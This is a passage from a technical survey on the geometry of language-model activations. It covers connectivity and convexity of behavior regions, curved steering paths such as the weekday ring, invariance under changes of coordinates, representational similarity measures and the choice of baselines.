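The zero-dimensional part of persistent homology is the relevant part for separation between classes. *HOLE* (2025) uses only this part because loops and cavities describe the shape of a single cloud. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracks both groups and loops in activations during training. It uses 250 prompts per condition at five layers and reduces each result to 41 summary numbers. These numbers can show that the geometry changed, but not how many refusal regions there are.

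An earlier study left out the number of pieces altogether. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, summed up the shape of a point cloud with a number called perforation,

φ = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …,

where H₁ counts loops, H₂ counts enclosed cavities, and so on. In small Pythia transformers, perforation fell below 2 early in training and stayed there, while in an older type of network, the LSTM, it rose to the mid-teens. They suggest that transformer activations form something like a solid ball. But two solid balls far apart also have no loops or cavities, so they get the same score of 0 as one. Each cloud in the study consisted of the tokens of a single sentence, so even a count of its pieces would have concerned words rather than behaviors.

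### What needs a path test

If two vectors of equal length both produce a behavior, their cosine c determines what fraction of that length their midpoint keeps, √((1 + c) / 2), as in the Tulu example. At a cosine of −1, the midpoint is zero, which leaves the model unmodified. If the unmodified model lacks the behavior, the region can't be convex, though a path around zero might still connect the two vectors. At a cosine of 0, the midpoint keeps 71% of the length, and the behavior may or may not occur there. Even a cosine of 1 doesn't guarantee that the behavior occurs everywhere between two vectors, since it could occur at v and 3v but fail at 2v.

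Clusters show that a sample of activations in the observed region is sparse between two groups at some scale. They don't show what the model would do with an activation placed in the gap, or whether adding one vector works for both groups, as the happy–sad vectors did in UniAR. To find out, researchers have to intervene along a path and score the behavior.

The cue vectors for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU would be good candidates, because their effect is large and four methods produce it at the same layer. If an averaged and an optimized vector are nearly perpendicular there, as they are on GPQA, the line between them would be a demanding test. The strength would need to be chosen carefully, because at strength 5 the midpoint could pass even if the optimized vector contributed nothing. That midpoint contains each vector at strength 2.5, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the averaged vector alone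 raised mentions of the cue by 0.28 at strength 2.5, 0.26 at 5 and 0.28 at 7.5.

The test should therefore use the lowest strength at which each vector still works. If the midpoint then keeps the effect, the two vectors must be adding to each other. If it loses the effect, the cause could be a gap between two regions or the 29% loss of length. Restoring that length would move the point off the straight line.

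## When the straight line leaves a region, does a curved path stay inside?

If the segment test fails, the region is not convex, but it may still be connected. In the ring-shaped region from earlier, the model answers in French whenever an activation is between 4 and 6 units from the origin. Two French activations at (5, 0) and (0, 5) fail the test because the midpoint of the line between them is only 3.5 units from the origin, inside the hole. Moving that midpoint outward to a distance of 5 gives a path of two straight pieces that stays between 4.6 and 5 units from the origin. This path is entirely inside the ring, so the two activations are in the same connected piece.

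An optimizer can search for a way to bend the line, which nobody can see in thousands of dimensions. It starts with the straight line, finds a point where the behavior fails, and moves that point until the behavior returns. It then checks the new segments of the path and repeats the process wherever the behavior still fails.

### Bending the line

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, built curved paths within the classification regions of CaffeNet, an image classifier. Their algorithm takes two images with the same predicted label. If the midpoint between them has a different label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that restores the original one. It then samples points along both halves of the path, and if any has the wrong label, it repeats the process on each half.

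They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three setups. The first image was always an ordinary photograph. The second was another photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else that they had altered to get that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight. But the regions weren't convex. A random mixture of two images from one region kept the label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it. Tests on pairs can therefore make a region look more convex than it is.

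In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) measured the loss along paths between images, because the loss rises before the label changes. They took two photographs, A and C, that the classifier GoogLeNet labeled confidently, and found the point B with the highest loss on the line between them. They then adjusted B by gradient descent to lower its loss, allowing only changes at right angles to the line so that B couldn't move toward either photograph. The adjusted image looked almost the same as B, and the loss stayed below 0.001 along the bent path from A through the adjusted image to C.

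Paths to altered photographs needed more bends than paths between ordinary ones. Along 5,000 straight lines between ordinary photographs, the loss typically peaked 0.47 above its value at the worse end. When one end was a photograph altered to get the same label, the loss typically peaked 5.30 above that value. Repeating the procedure on each half of the path removed these barriers too.

A path can also be built without an optimizer, by joining straight lines through other examples. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the straight lines between test images of ships stayed in the "ship" class, and chains of such lines connected every pair. This shows that these images are connected, but not that the region is star-shaped, as the paper calls it. The same method would suit shift adapters. If the straight line between two trained states left the region,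 a third state would still connect them if its straight lines to both stayed inside.

### What a path proves

If the behavior holds at every sampled point on a path, the path connects its endpoints within the region, unless it crosses a gap too narrow for the sampling to catch. Failing to find such a path is only weak evidence that the endpoints are disconnected, because the optimizer may have started badly or stopped too soon.

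In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes in regions by joining four images of one class into a loop and trying to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. In small networks with random weights, adjusted to predict a variety of classes, they succeeded for 877 of 1,520 loops. The other 643 searches reached their limit, which, as the researchers note, doesn't show that a surface is impossible.

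They also tried the method on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly failed on loops around the hole when the hole was at least as large as the search's resolution. A search for paths between steering vectors would benefit from a similar control, such as an artificial score with a known gap between two pieces. If the optimizer reported a path across that gap, its other paths would be suspect.

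A path may also be easy to find for reasons unrelated to training. Vrabel and colleagues connected pairs of optimized images in a network with random weights, using paths of four straight pieces. They suggest an explanation from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells link up. Suppose the input space is divided into small cubes, each with the same fixed probability of having the right output. In 4,096 dimensions, a cube shares a face with 8,192 others. Even if only one cube in 1,000 has the right output, a typical cube has about eight neighbors that a path can continue through. This explanation is a conjecture, since it treats the cubes as independent. If it holds for activations too, a path between two refusal vectors would prove that they are connected but would be weak evidence that training had gathered refusal into one place.

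*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) restates a theorem that every decision region of a network is connected if no layer is wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the neurons' response function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. The theorem doesn't cover language models, because their layers don't meet the width condition. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, expands 1,536 numbers into 8,960 neurons.

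### A ring of weekdays

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for curved paths by fitting a curve to activations and then moving along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token before the answer.

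To fit the *activation manifold* for weekdays, they reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation, then averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. This gave seven centers, arranged in calendar order around a loop. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, through all seven.

The *behavior manifold* is a similar curve through the model's average outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Taking square roots turns the list into a point on a sphere, and the distance between two outputs p and q becomes

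d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. This curve is also a loop for weekdays, because the model puts most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on that day's neighbors.

The researchers then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points from one day's center to another's, along either the curve or a straight line. At each point, they measured how far the output p was from the behavior manifold, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), where q is the nearest output on the manifold. The table gives the total for each path and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behavior manifold. Lower totals mean more natural outputs.

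| Concept | Departure, curve | Departure, line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Probability moved from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the line. This makes sense for a ring. If the seven centers were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between two days three apart would be only 0.22 of the radius from the circle's center, so it would be almost equally far from every day.

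The comparison is unfair to the straight line in one respect. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 main components of the activation and left the rest as the prompt had produced it, whereas the straight-line method replaced the whole activation with a mixture of averages, which also erased details of the prompt. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer baseline.

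We also can't tell from the scores whether the straight line leaves the region where the model names a weekday. A path from Tuesday to Friday that skips Wednesday is unnatural, but the model may still name a weekday at every point along it. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day, but the seven days together could still have had most of the probability. Adding up the seven probabilities at each point would settle this.

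### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call *pullback*. They chose 20 outputs along the behavior manifold and searched for activations that would produce them. The search began with the straight line between two centers and adjusted 10 control points on a flexible curve until the model's outputs matched the chosen ones. The search didn't use the activation manifold as a target, so the optimized path could have ended up off that manifold.

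They measured its agreement with the activation manifold as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the path to the manifold) / (sum of squared distances from the path to its own mean).

A path that lies exactly on the manifold scores 1.

| Concept | R² of optimized path | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

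The optimized paths bend toward the manifold, though the paths for the age concept remain far from it. Constraints on the search helped produce this bend. The search could change only the first 32 of the 64 main components, which are directions in which natural activations vary, and for every concept except weekdays, a small penalty kept the activations' lengths close to those of the end points. Without the penalty, the optimizer tended to drift toward much longer activations. This suggests that activations well away from the manifold can produce similar outputs, so the region for a behavior may be much larger than the curve through it.

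The target outputs also explain some of the bend. The model had to output Friday and Saturday on the way from Thursday to Sunday, so the path had to pass through regions where it outputs those days. The result supports the idea that the days are arranged in a loop, but it would look much the same whether or not the activations between days represent anything.

The same study reports a closer match in a small video model that predicts how a car moves on a hill. The optimized paths averaged 0.29 units from the manifold, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. But the researchers computed that model's "behavior" from each activation's distance to points on the fitted manifold, so matching the behavior was bound to pull the path toward the manifold.

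### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between weekdays have any meaning in the model. They built the ring in nearly the same way as the earlier study but steered at layer 2, at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, as in the earlier study.

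To measure sensitivity in every direction, they used the Jacobian J, here the matrix of rates at which the layer-28 activation changes with the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm is

‖J‖_F = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²).

A small push of length ε in a random direction typically moves the later activation by ε‖J‖_F / √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Natural activations tend to sit on plateaus where sensitivity is low, so a low norm ‖J‖_F suggests that a point resembles the model's natural activations. The norm had seven low points around the ring, one at each day. These lows extended inward and outward from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

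The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The steps along the ring are large, but the overall norm is only 12% higher between days in Llama and hardly differs in GPT-2 XL, so the norm is rather weak evidence that the arcs lie outside the activations the model normally produces. The steps are also inconclusive, since a model could represent time continuously and round it to the nearest day in later layers. Having a separate token for each day might also produce steps. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday tokens from the output, the pattern weakened but kept its seven peaks.

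Their other tests looked for something that the arcs might represent, such as time of day, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. In prompts that gave a clock time and a day, the time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time did. The researchers then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size off the ring, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

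Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the arcs between days with activations either. As the odds became more even, activations moved inward along one day's spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the center fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, with almost no change in angle. When the prompt favored the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke. Averaging the two days' activations would have given an angle halfway between them, so these activations followed neither the arc nor the straight line. Neighboring days were too close together for the test to separate them clearly.

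Finally, the researchers collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The activations seemed to fill the spaces between days, mostly because context shifted the whole ring rather than moving activations around it. When the researchers swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the activations formed seven clusters, and the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

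### Two positions in the sentence

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they examined different token positions. Gupta and colleagues mainly studied the token for a day already named in the text. That token is always one of seven words, so it isn't surprising that its activations form seven clusters. Wurgaft and colleagues studied the position just before the answer, where the answer isn't yet fixed, so an activation partway between two days seems more likely.

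However, the smooth response at that position is weak evidence of a continuous representation. At layer 28 of 32, little computation remains and the next-token scores follow the activation almost linearly, so moving gradually between any two activations tends to change the output gradually. The researchers also averaged each path over 16 prompts, which, as in the segment test, could hide jumps that occur at different points for different prompts.

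The weekday token seems better described as seven separate states with a fitted curve through them. The question is still open for the answer position. A fair test there would check whether individual natural prompts have activations that fall on the arcs. In a larger Llama model, Wurgaft and colleagues made the weekday questions harder by adding larger numbers of days, and the less certain answers formed separate rings, stacked roughly like a cylinder. So in both studies, uncertainty mainly changed something other than the position around the ring.

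### Between apples and bananas

A model's answers can change smoothly along a straight line between two words. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", which are the vectors that enter the first layer, and put the mixture into questions in place of a word. When they asked Llama 3 whether the mixture was red, its answer changed gradually from yes to no, but it answered that the mixture was a fruit all the way along. Mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" were likewise always animals according to the model, while its answer to whether they meow depended on the position along the line.

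So the "is a fruit" region contains this straight line, even though no token lies between its ends.

In Llama 3 and a few other models, the answer to a question about the mixture's most common color went from red to green to yellow. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that both fruits can be green. If green is a close second for each fruit, it can come first in their average, as "The" did in the average of two French adapters.

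They also interpolated between questions about 50 pairs of objects. To measure smoothness, they divided the steepest slope of each response by its total change. With position running from 0 to 1, a steady change scores 1, and a jump within one of their 40 steps would score 40. Responses changed more sharply in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 than in the other models. Applying this measure to the weekday ring would make the two results easier to compare, since "smooth" and "step-like" are matters of degree.

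### Concepts without an order

Almost all this evidence concerns concepts with a natural order. Weekdays, months, letters and ages have known neighbors, so researchers know where a curve should go. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) covers a continuous quantity, the mean of a bell curve from which a model predicts numbers. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700 made the predictions too spread out by the time they reached 500. Steering along the curve of activations for intermediate means kept the bell shape. Prompts can produce these intermediate means, so the curve has real activations to follow.

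*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) made the method work without a given order or labeled centers, but still tested it on arithmetic tasks. *Curveball Steering* tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that curved interventions helped mainly where activation space was strongly curved.

Personas are closer to refusal because they have no obvious order. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded activations for about 2,000 personas, linked each to its nearest neighbors and steered along the shortest route through these links between two personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, distance along these routes correctly predicted which of two personas behaved more like a third in 68.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance. *PersonaManifold* also reports more coherent personas partway along the curved routes than partway along straight lines.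 But the routes run from one recorded persona to the next, so points on them are usually close to a persona the model can already imitate. Separate states with short gaps between them could therefore give the same result.

### A test for refusal

Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the behaviors still to test. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions work about equally well, so suitable end points already exist. Even five directions together didn't reliably capture refusals in more general contexts.

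If the model stops refusing somewhere on the straight line between two of these vectors, the first curved path to try is an arc. For two perpendicular vectors a and b of equal length, the arc is a cos θ + b sin θ, with θ running from 0° to 90°. Every vector on the arc has the same length as a and b, while the midpoint of the straight line is 29% shorter. If the model refuses all along the arc, the two vectors are in the same connected piece of the region, and the straight line probably failed because its vectors were too short. If the arc fails too, an optimizer can bend the path further to raise the probability of a refusal where it is lowest. Researchers should then score full answers to new requests, because the optimizer might find vectors that make the model begin with "Sorry" and then comply.

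Such a path would show that the intervention region is connected, but not that refusal varies continuously inside the model. To test this, one could write requests that change gradually from one refused topic to another, such as from weapons to medical advice, and record their activations. If refusal is continuous, the activations should spread along a curve, and placing an activation partway along it at an early layer should produce a refusal suited to an intermediate request. If there are separate states, the activations should stay in two clusters, and each prompt's answer should switch abruptly from one kind of refusal to the other as the placed activation moves between them. The model might still refuse at every point between the clusters, so the set of activations that lead to a refusal could be connected even if the observed activations are not.

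## Which findings survive a change of layer, metric or baseline?

Steering around the weekday ring changed the output in steps at layer 2 but more smoothly at layer 28. Other shapes that researchers have found may also depend on where and how they measured. For some properties, we can prove mathematically whether they depend on these choices, without running an experiment.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

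Changing the coordinates of activation space preserves the number of connected pieces in a region if the change is continuous and has a continuous inverse, because every path inside the original region then becomes a path inside the new one. Rotating the axes, stretching some of them, or bending the whole space can all meet this condition.

Convexity survives a smaller class of changes, called affine, which turn x into Mx + c for some invertible matrix M and fixed vector c. They keep straight lines straight, because

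M(tx + (1 − t)y) + c = t(Mx + c) + (1 − t)(My + c).

Cosines survive only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

| Change of coordinates | Connectedness | Convexity | Nearest neighbors | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or uniform scaling | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Moving the origin | kept | kept | kept | can change |
| Stretching some axes more than others | kept | kept | can change | can change |
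| Continuous bending with a continuous inverse | kept | can change | can change | can change |

Stretching an axis can change the cosine between two vectors, but it can't split a region or make a convex one non-convex. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis tenfold turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98.

Language models stretch activations in a similar way. Before using an activation, a typical layer divides it by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a separate trained weight. The cosine between two activations can therefore be different after this rescaling than it was in the residual stream.

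### Later layers can merge pieces but not create them

If a set of activations at one layer is connected, meaning in one piece, the activations it produces at later layers are connected too. With the rest of the prompt fixed, a later activation is a continuous function of an earlier one, and continuous functions map connected sets to connected sets. This holds for one prompt at a time, because the same set can map to different places under two prompts.

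A region that is connected at a later layer can be disconnected at an earlier one. Suppose the later layers compute y = x², and the model answers in French when y is at least 1. At the later layer, the French region is a single interval that starts at 1. At the earlier layer, x has to be at least 1 or at most −1, so the region has two pieces. The points x = −2 and x = 2 both lead to y = 4, but the straight line between them passes through the points between −1 and 1, which are outside the region.

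Every token's region is convex at the last layer, but the earlier activations that lead to that token may form many separate pieces. Connectivity near the output is therefore weak evidence of connectivity in the middle of the model, while a connected region at an early layer is stronger evidence because the activations it leads to must also be connected at every later layer.

Shift adapters don't fit neatly into this scheme because they add a vector at every layer at once. The flat lines between them describe a region in the combined space of all layers. Researchers could get a result for one layer by training vectors for that layer alone and running the segment test on them, but Gröger and colleagues don't report such a test.

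### Plateaus at different depths

Janiak and colleagues did most of their interpolation after the first layer. They also tried it after layer 7 in Qwen2-1.5B, where the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle of the line. They compared the two sets of curves by eye and called the result preliminary.

Shinkle and Heimersheim studied the effect of depth more systematically in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They varied the layer where they interpolated and the layer where they recorded the result, then moved both together, a fixed distance apart. The plateaus became flatter and their borders sharper with more layers between the two. Over the same distance, early layers sharpened the borders more than late ones. These results come from example prompts in a single model.

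A small effect at each layer could produce this. If every layer stretched the space at a border by 10% (a made-up figure), the border would be 13 times steeper after the 27 layers that follow layer 1 of Qwen2-1.5B, but 7 times steeper after the 21 layers that follow layer 7. Because steepness builds up over all the later layers, a rule that counted only borders above some steepness would probably find more stable regions at layer 1 than at layer 7 of the same model.

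### Natural and synthetic activations, layer by layer

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson and colleagues measured how well norm growth at many layers separates natural activations from synthetic ones. They emphasize the highest scores, which come from different layers in different models. The table shows the AUROC at selected layers.

| Model and synthetic type | 1 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 36 |
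|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gaussian | 0.851 | 0.963 | 0.789 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.869 | 0.555 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, Gaussian | 0.618 | 0.808 | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.997 | 0.935 | 0.742 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B, Gaussian | 0.765 | 0.621 | 0.923 | 0.690 | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.836 | 0.478 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled | 0.927 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.835 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, shuffled | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.903 | 0.866 | – |
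| Qwen 3 8B, shuffled | 0.997 | 0.906 | 0.943 | 0.871 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.503 |

Picking the best layer always raises the reported AUROC, but here that explains little of the separation. If each test compared 128 natural activations with 128 synthetic ones and there were no real difference, the AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.036, and the best of 15 independent layers would typically score about 0.56. The separation in the middle layers is real, but it has disappeared at the last layer tested in Qwen.

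The evidence for separate basins is narrower. Finlayson and colleagues tested the ridge of high speed between two natural activations over one block of layers per model. When they sent circles around one activation through a single layer, natural and synthetic activations had similar speed profiles. The profiles differed once they used pairs of activations and several layers. Because they changed both at once, it's unclear how much the extra layers matter.

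### Changing the measure of distance

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the widest set of checks, on their finding that the edge of a plateau bulges outward (an exponent p above 2). Their main measure was L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two activations. They also tried cosine distance and KL divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change. In other runs they

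- halved and doubled the threshold at which a plateau counts as broken;
- changed activations at layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of 2;
- recorded the effect at layers 30 and 35 instead of 40;
- added vectors instead of rotating activations;
- used Wikipedia text in English and Chinese, and computer code;
- repeated the experiment in five more models.

For contrastive directions, the mean of p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout.

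The threshold check is also a test of their formula. They model the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p),

where the fᵢ are special directions, the wᵢ are their weights, and F can be any increasing function. All pushes that just reach a given threshold then have the same value of the sum, so p shouldn't depend on the threshold or on F. A steady drift in p as the threshold rose would have counted against the formula. Doubling the threshold is about as far as the check can go, because the usual threshold is half of the largest response to the weaker direction.

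The researchers first tried one threshold for all directions. Under KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, so some never reached the threshold and others reached it almost at once. They then set a threshold for each pair instead.

These checks cover contrastive directions but not the random controls. A p of 2.3 under KL divergence is evidence of special directions only if random directions still give a p of about 2 under the same metric. That seems likely but is worth confirming.

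Plateaus don't depend on a single measure. Heimersheim and Mendel observed them with KL divergence, L2 distance and cosine similarity, along both straight lines and arcs of constant length.

The gain from steering to the bottom of a basin also holds under a second measure. Besides the most likely next token, Finlayson and colleagues recorded the total probability of all non-Chinese tokens. On web text, this probability was 10.43% with a tuned strength, 9.17% with the adaptive method and 7.66% with the oracle. The adaptive method closes 45% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on this measure, compared with 37% for the top token alone.

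### Changing the behavior score

The behavior score defines the region, so changing the score can change the region. But replacing a score s with g(s), where g is an increasing function, leaves the region the same if the threshold λ is also replaced with g(λ), because s(v) ≥ λ exactly when g(s(v)) ≥ g(λ). Only the percentages change; for example, a path that keeps 90% of a score keeps 81% of its square.

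Scores that rank vectors differently define different regions. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on AxBench, a benchmark that steers Gemma-2-2B toward 500 concepts. A judge model rates each answer for concept expression, instruction following and fluency, and these ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 2. Raising the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.03 increased the judge's score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered adherence from 0.090 to 0.064. At the higher rate, the concept appeared in more answers, but the wording was less like the reference answer. If the threshold for each score fell between its two values, the region defined by the judge's score would contain only the vectors trained at the higher rate, and the region defined by adherence would contain only those trained at the lower rate.

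### RSA, CKA and mutual nearest neighbors

A sharper disagreement arose when Gröger and colleagues compared whole sets of trained states. They trained a shift adapter for each of 75 behaviors, including languages, personas and output formats, in each of 14 models. They then asked whether more capable models arrange their 75 states more alike. The models have different coordinates, so the researchers couldn't compare the states directly. They compared the pattern among the states in one model with the pattern in another, using three measures:

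- *RSA* (representational similarity analysis) starts from the cosine between every two states in a model, which gives 2,775 cosines for 75 states. The score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists.
- *CKA* (centered kernel alignment) subtracts the mean state and compares inner products, which depend on length as well as angle. If the rows of X and Y are the centered states of the two models, linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.
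- *Mutual nearest neighbors* finds the k states closest to each state in both models. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common.

Rotating one model's space changes none of these scores, but other changes can affect some scores more than others. Suppose model A has four states at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B has the same states, but the first two are ten times as long. The cosines between states are the same in both models, so RSA is 1. CKA is 0.71, because the two long states dominate the inner products. With k = 2, mutual nearest neighbors gives 0.75, because the two short states are closest to each other in model B.

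For each of the 91 pairs of models, the researchers measured capability by how well the weaker model predicts Wikipedia text. Similarity rose with capability under RSA (rank correlation 0.68, p = 0.003) and under mutual nearest neighbors (0.40, p = 0.033). Under CKA the correlation was −0.38, with p = 0.93 in a one-sided test for a rise. A fall this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so there isn't good evidence that similarity falls with capability either.

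The disagreement between CKA and RSA might come from the lengths of the states, which affect only CKA. In the experiments on four traits, the best learning rate varied 40-fold across models and about as widely between traits within a model. This may have made some trained states much longer than others for reasons unrelated to the behavior. Recomputing CKA with every state scaled to length 1 would test this.

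### How high is chance?

CKA can also be high for unrelated data. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the claim that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, even across text and images. They show that for two unrelated sets of n points in d dimensions, the average CKA is roughly proportional to d/n when n is large. The average mutual nearest-neighbor score is k/(n − 1) in any dimension, where k is the number of neighbors compared for each point.

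CKA can be close to 1 even for unrelated representations when the number of dimensions, d, is much larger than the number of points, n. If the points vary equally in every direction, its chance level is about d/(n + d), which would be 0.98 for 75 states at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Real states probably vary along far fewer directions, which lowers the figure. For the same 75 states, the chance level of mutual nearest neighbors with k = 10 would be about 0.14.

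Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates scores further, and deeper models have more pairs to search. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffle which item in one model corresponds to which item in the other, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search over layers. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a score s becomes

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

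For 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between mutual nearest neighbors and capability stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same correction to every measure it uses.

The study of 75 behaviors already includes a correction by shuffling, so inflated chance levels can't fully explain its disagreement. However, if τ is close to 1, the correction magnifies small differences. With τ at 0.98, scores of 0.985 and 0.99 become 0.25 and 0.50. The earlier paper's explanation, that models converge on neighbors but not on overall geometry, doesn't fit well either, because RSA showed the clearest rise and it uses the cosines between all the states, near and far.

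Shuffling all 75 behaviors may be too weak a control, because two models could beat it merely by keeping languages apart from personas. In the earlier paper, Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need a restricted shuffle. Here, that would mean swapping languages only with languages and personas only with personas. Agreement also varies with depth, peaking 43% of the way through the models and falling toward the output under both RSA and mutual nearest neighbors.

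### Controls from weak to strong

Controls for single vectors and activations range roughly from the weakest, which have almost nothing in common with the vector or activation being tested, to the strongest, which differ from it only in the behavior or concept.

| Control | What it has in common with the real thing | False conclusion it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Number of dimensions | This direction matters, when every direction has the same effect |
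| Random direction of matched length | Length | The direction matters, when any push of that size would do |
| Shuffled coordinates | Mean and spread of each coordinate | Natural activations are special, when a few large coordinates explain the result |
| Matched covariance | Relations between pairs of coordinates too | Natural activations are special, when their main directions of variation explain the result |
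| Random differences of activations | Origin in real activations | The direction represents a concept, when any difference between texts would do |
| Another behavior's vector | Method of construction and a real effect on behavior | The result is specific to one behavior, when any working vector would do |

In the table of norm growth, shuffled activations are easier than Gaussian ones to distinguish from natural activations at most layers. A study with only the shuffled control would therefore have overstated how distinctive natural activations are.

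A better baseline weakened one early result about plateaus. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that pushing an activation x toward another real activation changed GPT-2's output sooner than pushing it toward a random point with matched covariance. This suggested that the model is especially sensitive to the features that distinguish real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later pointed out that this comparison is flawed because a push from x toward a target y has the direction y − x, so it also removes part of x.

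They replaced this direction with y₁ − y₂, the difference between two unrelated activations, and tested it on about 2 million tokens. The output then changed less, and real and random activations gave almost the same curves. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result.

The flaw may not explain everything in the original post. Heimersheim and Mendel also rotated activations at constant length, where subtracting x makes no difference because a rotation toward y − x follows the same arc as a rotation toward y. Real targets still changed the output sooner. But Heimersheim and Mendel had only a few examples, and Lee and Heimersheim tested straight pushes at a later layer, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

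The new baseline also removed an apparent problem with sparse autoencoders. Researchers had been puzzled that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes the output much more than moving it the same distance in a purely random direction. The reconstruction's effect looked fairly normal at layer 6 when compared with moving along a difference of activations, though the comparison varied considerably between layers.

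The bulging plateau edge has held up under a control of this kind, since it appears with contrastive directions but not with random differences of activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activations in both cases, so at a given angle the original activation shrinks by the same amount whatever the direction.

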